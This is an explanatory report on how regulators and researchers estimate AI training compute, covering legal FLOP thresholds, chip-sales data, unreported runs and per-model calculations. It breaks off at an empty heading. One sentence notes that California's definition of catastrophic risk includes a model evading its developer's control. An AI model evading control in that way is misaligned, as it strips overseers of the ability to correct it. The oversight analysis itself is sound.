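# Estimating total AI training compute and unreported training runs for oversight

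## Training compute, unreported runs and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models need extra oversight. Their rules cover developers whose models take more than a set number of operations to train, and few others. These rules are hard to apply because no public body keeps a complete record of the world's AI chips, the share of their time spent on training, or large training runs. Researchers try to estimate these figures from chip sales, published details of models, electricity use and other evidence.

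### Operations, speed and chips

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that most AI training uses. FLOP per second measures speed, as kilometres per hour does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running for a week therefore performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and two reach the same total in half a week.

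Specialists confuse total operations with operations per second in print. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second in a passage about the laws that count total operations. Taken literally, that would make the threshold 10^26 operations per second, which only a developer with about a hundred billion Nvidia H100 processors could reach. The slip is understandable, because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked by President Trump, used both measures. It set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and a separate threshold, in operations per second, for computing clusters.

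A training run is the process that spends these operations. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and during the run a computer exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters step by step. Developers usually begin with one long run on a broad body of data (pre-training) and follow it with shorter stages, such as fine-tuning, that shape the model for use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that turns chips into operations:

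C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L their running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed achieved in practice. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because machines fail. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the same hours would give about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

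Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one H100. At the two peak speeds just given, an A100 counts as roughly 0.32 of an H100. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with the same total may train models at rather different rates.

### From chips to runs: four quantities

People who ask how much AI training is going on may mean any of four quantities, and evidence about one is often little help in estimating another.

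The compute stock is the combined processing speed of all AI chips in existence at a given time, and its natural unit is the H100-equivalent. A hypothetical stock of one million H100-equivalents, running at peak speed for a whole year, would perform about 3.1 × 10^28 FLOP, or 1.6 × 10^28 at 50% utilisation. The work done in a year also depends on when chips arrive and whether they are in use. Chips that arrive in December contribute at most one month of work that year, and chips that sit in a warehouse or an unfinished building contribute none.

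Only part of the year's computation is training. Much of the rest is inference, the running of finished models for users. The training share also depends on whether one counts chip time or operations. Suppose a company splits its chip time evenly between training and inference, with 40% utilisation in training and 10% in inference. Training then takes half the chip time but performs 80% of the operations. An estimate of the training share is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which of the two it measures.

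Finally, even someone who knew the chip stock exactly could not tell from it how many training runs crossed a legal threshold, because the same total compute can be divided among runs in many ways. If a quarter of the hypothetical stock's yearly operations went into training, the total would be about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP. That is enough for one run of that size, 38 runs just above 10^26 FLOP, or about 380 runs just above 10^25 FLOP, which would all be over the EU's threshold for systemic risk but under California's threshold. The total also has to cover experiments and abandoned attempts, as well as the final training runs that produce models meant for use.

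### The legal lines

The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, which places it in a class "with systemic risk" that carries heavier duties. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the obligations for general-purpose models in place.

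California, New York and Illinois all use the same higher threshold of 10^26 operations. California's statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January text of an amendment to the state's RAISE Act, uses the same figure and nearly the same wording. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, the figure appears in the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the enacted law, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Web copies of both misprint the figure as "1026". Greenberg Traurig's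 *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the dates for the Illinois law.

| Jurisdiction | More than | What the line marks | Status | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose AI model (indicative) | Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 26 |
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | AI Act, duties in application since August 2025 | 2,600 |
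| California | 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Enacted September 2025 | 26,000 |
| New York | 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Amended March 2026, in effect from January 2027 | 26,000 |
| Illinois | 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Signed July 2026, in effect from January 2027, many duties from 2028 | 26,000 |

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also use the 10^26 threshold. The three state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so compute is not their only test.

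The thresholds also differ in what compute they count, so one model can have several correct totals. All three states add fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes to the original run. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even the samples that the developer discards. It leaves out safety testing, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, so a small model can stay under the threshold even if much of its ability comes from a parent far above it. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators count only pre-training. They reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to pre-training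 compute, but developers have since begun to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is attractive as a legal threshold mainly because developers can estimate it before the model exists. They have to reserve chips for large runs in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. A model's abilities can't be tested until there is a model, and its number of users is unknown until release. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that it tracks capability (larger runs have tended to produce more able models, a pattern known as scaling laws), and that it tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. They also argue that outside parties can verify it. This last claim seems to me the weakest when the developer owns its data centres. A cloud company can see how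 many chips a customer rented and for how long, but a developer with its own chips has no such third party. Heim and Koessler do not claim that compute measures danger, since some models trained with little compute may be risky and some trained with a great deal may be harmless. Better algorithms also lower the compute that a given ability requires. They therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter to identify which models to examine, and other tests to decide what the developer must do.

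### Six ways for a run to go unreported

A filter of this kind can only catch runs that somebody knows about. An unreported run is one whose existence or size is missing from the record in question, whether or not anyone had a duty to report it. A run can be unreported in one record but not in another, since a developer may have given the Commission confidential information that is on no public list. Runs go missing for six reasons, and more than one can apply to the same run.

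Some well-known models have no published figure for training compute. California's law requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and the report covers the model's release date, languages and intended uses but not its training compute. A developer whose model is above the EU's 10^25 threshold must give the Commission a figure. For a regulator, a missing compute figure for a known model is the least serious of the gaps that involve large models, because the regulator knows the model exists and whom to ask.

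A model that a company trains for its own use and never announces is more troubling. It can be among the most capable in the world without appearing on any public list, and some of the harms that legislators had in mind do not depend on release. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, includes a model that evades its developer's control. But the state requires a public transparency report only when the developer makes a model available to others. For internal use, the developer sends confidential summaries to a state office. EU duties apply to models on the European market, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends them to some internal uses, such as processes essential to a service that the company sells.

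At the other end, some models are too minor for anyone to list. A very large number of firms and universities could train a model at the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, since this takes only 26 H100s and three months. I doubt that a regulator concerned with catastrophic risk gains much by tracking down each of these models. It may still need to know roughly how much compute they use in total to tell how much is left for large runs.

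Experiments and abandoned runs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A developer may try many small versions of a model before the final run, or stop a big run halfway because it is going badly. Much of this work is properly left out of any model's official total. But it complicates compute accounting, in which an inspector compares the chip time a site had available with the chip time its declared work accounts for. Legitimate experiments will leave a gap between the two, and that gap could hide a secret run. An abandoned run can also pose a risk, because it leaves a partly trained model that someone can use or continue training. California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model with the intention of passing the compute threshold.

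Some training runs go unreported even though the law required someone to report them. In the EU, a developer that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine. Not all of these failures involve bad faith. The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer who follows this guidance and estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may actually have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

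The remaining kind is a run that someone hides on purpose, which may break no law. The New York and Illinois acts both exclude governments from their definitions of a "person", so on a plain reading a state agency could secretly train a model above 10^26 operations without violating either. These runs differ from the others because the evidence for them has to come from something other than the developer's word, such as chip purchases, power use, inspections or whistleblowers. A hidden run above a legal threshold should worry regulators most, and lists of announced models are least helpful for finding one. I think large internal models are the next most worrying, for much the same reason.

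### Figures that hold still and figures that move

A regulator who wants to know how many runs cross a threshold can use two kinds of estimate. The first is a list of identified models with an estimate for each. Anyone can check an entry, and the list changes mostly when models are added, but it omits any model its compilers haven't heard of. The second starts from the total capacity of the world's chips and works down to the runs. It aims to include every run, identified or not, but its figures, including those for past years, change whenever the assumptions do. With the imaginary stock of a million H100-equivalents, raising the training share from 25% to 35% would make room for fifteen more runs above 10^26 in a past year, even though nobody had discovered a new run.

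The difference matters to the law because a threshold can be absolute or relative. Those in the table are absolute thresholds, fixed numbers of operations that a developer can compare with its own run regardless of what other developers do. A relative threshold, set as a fraction of the largest run to date, would keep pace with the industry, but a new estimate of someone else's run could bring a developer under the rule or release it. The EU already mixes the two to some extent. Its 10^25 threshold is fixed, but a developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the "most advanced models", a standard that the Commission expects to rise. Regulators therefore have to choose between stable figures that omit some runs and changing figures that aim to include them all.

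## Chip sales and ownership records as evidence of total compute

An estimate meant to cover every training run has to start with a record of the world's AI chips. Sales are the obvious source because chip companies report revenue to their investors every quarter. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, is built on those reports. Epoch AI also draws on the sales data to estimate who owns the chips and who uses them, so an error in the sales figures can carry over into both estimates.

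### From revenue to chips

The method works best for Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, which was $131.4 billion from February to October 2025, and takes the $111.0 billion that Nvidia labels "compute", leaving out networking equipment. Compute revenue still includes a little software and cloud rental, so the researchers assume that 95 to 99% of it comes from hardware. They then split each quarter's hardware revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish that split consistently, but it reveals much of it in its earnings commentary. In spring 2025, for example, it put its new Blackwell generation at nearly 70% of compute revenue. The researchers divide each model's revenue by its average price to estimate the number of chips sold, then convert that number to H100-equivalents.

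Epoch AI attributes about $23.3 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2025 to the B300, one of the Blackwell chips. Each chip sells for roughly $43,000, which implies about 541,000 chips. One B300 counts as about 2.53 H100s, so the total is 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million. To calculate the interval, Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, draws values from those ranges many times, and measures how much the result varies.

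The price per chip is uncertain because customers pay different amounts and some buy whole servers rather than chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. The second figure is much closer to Huang's count, which is partly why Epoch AI raised its price ranges. Its model now gives 4.3 million Hopper chips. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI adjusted the prices with Huang's figure in view.

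The match is worse for Blackwell. Huang's statement implies 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025 (he said 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately). The model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. If Huang is right and the missing chips are as fast as the rest, the model undercounts Blackwell by nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents and overcounts Hopper by 0.3 million.

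### Makers that publish less

Other makers do not publish comparable figures, so the researchers use a different chain of evidence for each.

| Maker | Main evidence | How Epoch AI gets to a number of chips | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarterly compute revenue, a few shipment totals | Revenue of each model divided by its price | Prices, split between generations |
| Google | Revenue of its supplier, Broadcom | Google's estimated spending divided by a modelled price | Mix of chip versions, Broadcom's profit margin |
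| Amazon | One disclosed total for one chip | The disclosure, spread over time with analysts' help | Newest and oldest chips |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue that includes ordinary processors | Estimated AI share divided by price | AI share in 2025 |
| Huawei | Outside analysts' counts | A judgement between the analysts | Analysts disagree widely |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from its annual report | Units minus small embedded chips | Speed of the chip |

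Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom. Broadcom reports its AI revenue and has said that custom chips make up roughly 65 to 70% of it. After subtracting other customers' spending, Epoch AI estimates that Google paid $7 to $7.5 billion for TPUs in 2024 and about $12 billion in 2025. TPUs have no list price, so Epoch estimates one by adding Broadcom's margin to the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. It thinks the margin is around 60% but could be anywhere from 50 to 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the bottom of that range and $2,860 at the top, so the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower price. Epoch's median price for the newest TPU version in its model is $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

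The estimate for AMD relies mainly on the company's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. AMD does not regularly report revenue from these chips separately from that of its ordinary server processors, and for the second quarter of 2025 the researchers could only narrow the AI share of data-centre revenue to between 25 and 40%.

Figures for Huawei come from outside analysts. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000, a number that may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch AI estimated 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That range seems too narrow, because even if all the chips in the Commerce Department's projection were the faster model, they would amount to only about 150,000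 H100-equivalents, far below the interval's lower bound. According to a note in the dataset, the Huawei intervals should not be taken too literally.

Amazon is the most instructive case because it disclosed a figure after the first estimate was made. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two large data centres and guesses about their share of Amazon's fleet. In late January, Epoch noted in the dataset that it was relatively confident shipments had passed 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". The first estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Correcting it removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, which was only about 5% of the world total at the time but a large error for a single maker. The case shows how much estimates for less open companies can depend on whether those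 companies choose to disclose their figures.

### The total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated global AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026. The announcement included no error range for the total. Most of the intervals for individual chips and quarters extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but they are narrower for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the compute. If every Nvidia estimate were off by about 17% in the same direction, the limit of the B300's interval, the world total would change by roughly 10%.

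Epoch AI's later documentation gives a cumulative total of about 20 million, with over 10 million sold in 2025. The difference between 15 and 20 million isn't only growth, because the January data on Nvidia stopped in late October 2025, and Epoch AI has since added Cambricon and cut the Amazon figure.

Estimates of growth have changed too. Using data that began in 2022, Epoch AI found that capacity was growing 3.3 times a year (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1), or doubling every seven months. Epoch AI fitted this trend to the chips sold each quarter, not to the accumulated stock, although its summary describes it as growth in total capacity. In late October 2026, it published a slower figure: since 2024, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year, or doubled every nine months. Unlike the earlier estimate, this one excludes 2023, when the H100 arrived in volume and quarterly additions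 grew about sixfold.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a further update of the sales data on 24 November 2026. If additions have grown 2.5 times from the 10 million H100-equivalents of 2025, they will total about 25 million in 2026, and the stock will be near 45 million at the end of the year. This is an extrapolation from the published trend, but it suggests that anyone still using the January figure late in the year could be too low by a factor of three.

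### Why an earlier series grew more slowly

An older estimate, also from Epoch AI, covers only Nvidia and puts the growth in computing power since 2019 at 2.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5. Over five years, growth of 2.3 times a year multiplies the stock by 64, while 3.3 times a year multiplies it by 391.

The older series starts from known data centres. The researchers listed the chips in each, multiplied the quantities by price, and compared the total with Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The known sites accounted for only about 20% of that revenue, so the researchers scaled up the chip numbers to match, assuming that the missing sites held the same mix of chip models. They also allowed three months between sale and first use, removed chips as they wore out, and fitted the trend to the remaining stock. They measured speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while the newer dataset uses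 8-bit. The 8-bit speed is twice the 16-bit speed on the H100 and most other AI chips, so the choice makes little difference to the estimated growth rate.

The different starting years do not fully explain the difference in growth rates. In the older series, the stock rises from about 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP per second at the end of 2021 to 3.9 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, which is still growth of about 2.3 times a year. The newer dataset's wider coverage does not explain the difference either. Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter that dataset only in 2024, but a trend fitted to the Nvidia entries alone, for 2022 to 2024, shows growth of about 3.5 times a year.

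Most of the gap between the two growth rates seems to come from comparing a stock of chips with quarterly sales. The stock includes every older chip still in service, so it responds slowly when sales surge, as they did in 2023. Adding the newer dataset's Nvidia sales for 2022 to 2024 to the older series' stock at the end of 2021 gives a total that grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, close to the older figure. So the two series are mostly compatible, and the lower rate is the better measure of how fast the stock grew in those years.

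The two series also agree fairly well on the amount of compute. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the older series' 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP per second is about 3.9 million H100-equivalents. The newer Nvidia entries for 2022 to 2024 add up to 4.7 million, or 3.5 million without the final quarter. Under the older series' three-month delay, much of that quarter's compute would not yet have been running. The agreement is some evidence for the estimates because the two methods count chips differently, although both depend on Nvidia's reported revenue.

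### Chips that are missing, idle or in the wrong place

The sales count leaves out several makers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, mostly weak ones, and Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova also make AI chips. Epoch AI thinks the untracked makers together hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Its researchers say this rests partly on tacit knowledge, since they would expect to have heard about a company that had reached AMD's size. That inference is reasonable for companies that want customers, but weaker for a state programme that does not. Even a 10% gap would be large, because 10% of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

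The sales dataset also does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. The Nvidia-only series used an average chip life of five years, a middle value between evidence for about three years and evidence for about nine. Across that range of lifetimes, its total varied only between about 3 and 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second. These losses matter little for now because the stock is young, with over half of it sold within a single year. They would matter much more if sales levelled off.

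The delay between sale and use is a bigger problem. A chip counts as sold when its maker delivers it, but the buyer may still need to install it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that half a quarter to two quarters pass between Nvidia's booking of a sale and the chip's first use. If sales grew by 2.5 times over 2025, about a third of the year's 10 million H100-equivalents came in the last quarter. A one-quarter delay would leave around 3.4 million of them not yet installed at the end of the year, or about a sixth of the stock. A half-quarter delay would leave about a twelfth of the stock not yet installed, and a two-quarter delay nearly a third.

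Smuggling hardly affects the estimate of total compute, but it does distort ownership records. When a reseller diverts a chip to China, Nvidia has already booked the revenue, so the chip is counted under the wrong owner. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and some buyers get around the rules through third countries. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared customs records and found that China had registered $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had registered only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it isn't proof, since two customs services can record the same shipment differently. The comparison also covers only one route.

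At $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, which covers most of the server prices that Epoch AI has collected, $3.2 billion would buy about 64,000 to 128,000 chips. This range reflects only uncertainty about price. It doesn't account for chips smuggled by other routes or the possibility that part of the gap has an innocent explanation. If the chips are H100s, they make up well under 1% of the world's stock, but that is still enough to matter to a regulator looking for hidden runs. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 26,000 H100s, so even 64,000 would be enough for two such runs at once if someone had gathered them in one place.

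The sales count also doesn't show where the chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of large installations captures 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a survey that uses satellite images among other evidence, had reached an estimated 44% by September 2026. Both percentages use an estimate of the world's chips as the denominator, so when researchers revise the sales figures, the estimated coverage of every such list changes, even if the list itself stays the same.

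### Owners and users

Ownership records narrow the search somewhat. The largest buyers are Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, often called hyperscalers. To estimate their purchases, Epoch AI takes Nvidia's statements about its biggest customers, divides the total among the companies with the help of financial analysts, and checks the result against each company's spending on equipment. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7 to 8%.

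For several quarters, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data-centre revenue. That group seems to exclude Meta, which is not a big cloud company. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers", a group that included Meta, made up slightly over half. The share from the original four companies therefore fell, because five companies now made up about the same share as four had before.

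The five companies probably hold around 60% of AI compute across all chipmakers. Nvidia chips made up about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the five bought about 55% of those, their Nvidia chips alone make up 36% of the world total. Google's and Amazon's own chips make up much of the third that Nvidia didn't make, and AMD sold most of its AI chips to Meta and Microsoft. This concentration helps regulators, because a handful of American companies could report on more than half of the world's AI chips. Compute is also concentrated by country. Using customs data, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

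The rest is harder to trace. Besides the Chinese holdings, it includes a category labelled "Other", mostly Nvidia chips, for which Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown. Smaller cloud companies, ordinary businesses and governments would all fall into this category. The ownership estimates also do not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China. An unreported run by an unfamiliar developer would most likely use chips from this remainder, which has the least complete records.

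Ownership records don't always show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of theirs, so a list of owners would put those chips under Microsoft, Amazon and others. Epoch AI therefore estimates chips by user separately. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling and estimates that this power would support 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second method divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two methods differ more, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

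The estimate for Anthropic is less certain because the main evidence is a memo from OpenAI, a competitor, to its investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but reports of cloud spending indicate that it spent only 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or bias in OpenAI's account could explain the difference. The estimate is 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many of the chips are Amazon's.

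Even with perfect data, a developer's total would depend on what one counts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and OpenAI neither pays for those chips nor controls them. Anthropic has similar arrangements with its cloud partners, but it pays for the compute and books all the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so it excludes this compute for OpenAI and includes it for Anthropic. It says the choice may move a developer's figure by about 10 to 25%, which for OpenAI would be 170,000 to 440,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator comparing the two companies would need one rule for both. For training thresholds, excluding this compute makes more sense, since a developer can't train a model on chips it doesn't control.

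At the end of 2025, the two companies together used about 15% of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* likewise concludes that the leading developers as a group don't use most of it. These shares may not last. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

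### How many runs the stock could support

The European Commission's formula for the compute of one model can also turn a stock of chips into a year's worth of operations. Take the January total of 15 million H100-equivalents, a speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each, an assumed utilisation of 35%, and the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year:

15 × 10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP

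That is enough for about 1,600 runs of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold set by American states, if the chips were used for nothing else all year. Each million H100-equivalents could support about 109 such runs a year.

The figure is sensitive to seemingly minor assumptions. It uses the speed for 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI notes that the major developers now widely use 8-bit formats in training. Using the 8-bit speed doubles the number of possible runs.

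| Case | Possible runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|
| 15 million H100-equivalents, 16-bit, 35% utilisation | 1,600 |
| The same with 50% utilisation | 2,300 |
| The same with 8-bit arithmetic and 35% utilisation | 3,300 |
| 20 million H100-equivalents, 16-bit, 35% utilisation | 2,200 |
| 20 million, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 6,200 |
| OpenAI's chips alone at the end of 2025, 16-bit, 35% utilisation | 190 |

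So 1,600 is a rough ceiling under middling assumptions rather than a strict maximum, and the true number of runs must be far lower. Much of the world's AI hardware answers users' requests or selects advertisements, and estimating the share that goes to training is a separate, difficult problem. Many chips are also poorly suited to training. Google designed several TPU versions mainly for running finished models, and Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has only about 15% of an H100's speed. Other chips are in clusters too small for a run of this size. A total in H100-equivalents doesn't reflect any of these differences. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

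The calculation also treats the number of chips as fixed, but over half of the chips that existed at the end of 2025 had been added that year, and there were many more than 15 million during 2026.

A deeper problem is that a single hidden training run is too small to detect in an estimate of the world's total compute, and no plausible improvement in sales data would change that. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 0.06% of what 15 million H100-equivalents could do in a year. Epoch AI removed 0.7 million H100-equivalents from its estimate because of Amazon's disclosure, a correction equal to a year's compute for about 80 such runs.

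Sales data are more useful for ruling out large numbers of training runs. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chips in 2025, each equivalent to roughly a quarter of an H100. Running all of them for a year at 35% utilisation would provide enough compute for about three training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so nobody could have trained dozens of models above that threshold in a year on those chips alone. OpenAI has enough compute for 190 such runs a year, so the same reasoning rules out almost nothing in its case.

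## Estimates of the compute behind a single model

Chip sales show roughly how much training the world's hardware could support, but a legal threshold applies to one model at a time. Regulators could easily check models against the threshold if developers published the training compute of each one. The leading companies mostly keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it from whatever else those companies reveal. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and listed another 86 that might qualify but whose developers had published too little to tell.

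An outsider can estimate the compute used to train a model either from the size of the model and its training data, which give the number of arithmetic operations, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If the developer has published neither set of figures, the outsider can, as a last resort, infer the compute from the model's test scores.

### Counting operations

The operation count needs two numbers: P, the number of parameters in the model, and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processed in training. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the total is about

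C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The computer first multiplies every parameter by some value and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter.

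Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test case because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well under half of California's threshold. Meta's technical report gives the same total. The formula leaves out some arithmetic, chiefly the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. Including it would add only a few per cent for Llama, though the share grows with the length of text a model reads at once.

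The operation count is accurate to within several per cent when the inputs are published. If an analyst has to guess them, the errors multiply, so setting both P and D 20% too high makes the total 44% too high.

In a sparse model, also called a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P should count only those active for a given token. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, has 236 billion parameters but uses about 21 billion for each token, and it was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI uses. Using all 236 billion by mistake would give 1.1 × 10^25, which is eleven times too high and would place the model above the EU's threshold.

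### Counting chips

The hardware count is the European Commission's formula: chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time, a figure that already combines the number of chips with how long they ran. At the H100's peak speed, those hours would come to

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Meta's technical report gives utilisation as 38 to 43%, which lowers the hardware count to between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25. This is 10 to 25% above the operation count. Lost time probably explains most of the gap. Meta says its chips were doing useful training a little over 90% of the time, and much of the rest went on recovering from hardware failures. If a tenth of the chip-hours produced nothing, the hardware count falls to between 3.8 and 4.2 × 10^25, which agrees with the operation count.

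Meta supplied nearly every number in this check, so the agreement is better evidence that the methods work than that Meta was honest. Still, a developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify its figures for tokens, chip-hours and utilisation so that they matched. It could not easily falsify the parameter count of a model that anyone can download, such as Llama.

Utilisation is often the weakest input, because outsiders can rarely observe it. Rahman and colleagues assumed 30 to 50% when they calculated typical training costs. Applying that range to Llama's chip-hours gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so an analyst who knew the hours exactly could still overestimate the compute by 45%.

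A wrong guess about the number format causes a larger error. The H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and the gap is wider on newer hardware. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about training compute, puts it at 4.4 times for Nvidia's Rubin chips in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. An analyst who assumes 8-bit training on Rubin when the developer used 16-bit would overestimate the model's training compute more than fourfold.

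When a company reveals only what it spent, estimators can divide that amount by the hourly rental price of a chip to get chip-hours, as Epoch AI did for the French model Mistral Large. The resulting estimate can be very imprecise. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI could only narrow the training compute to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That range extends from just above the EU's threshold to California's.

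### Inferring compute from test scores

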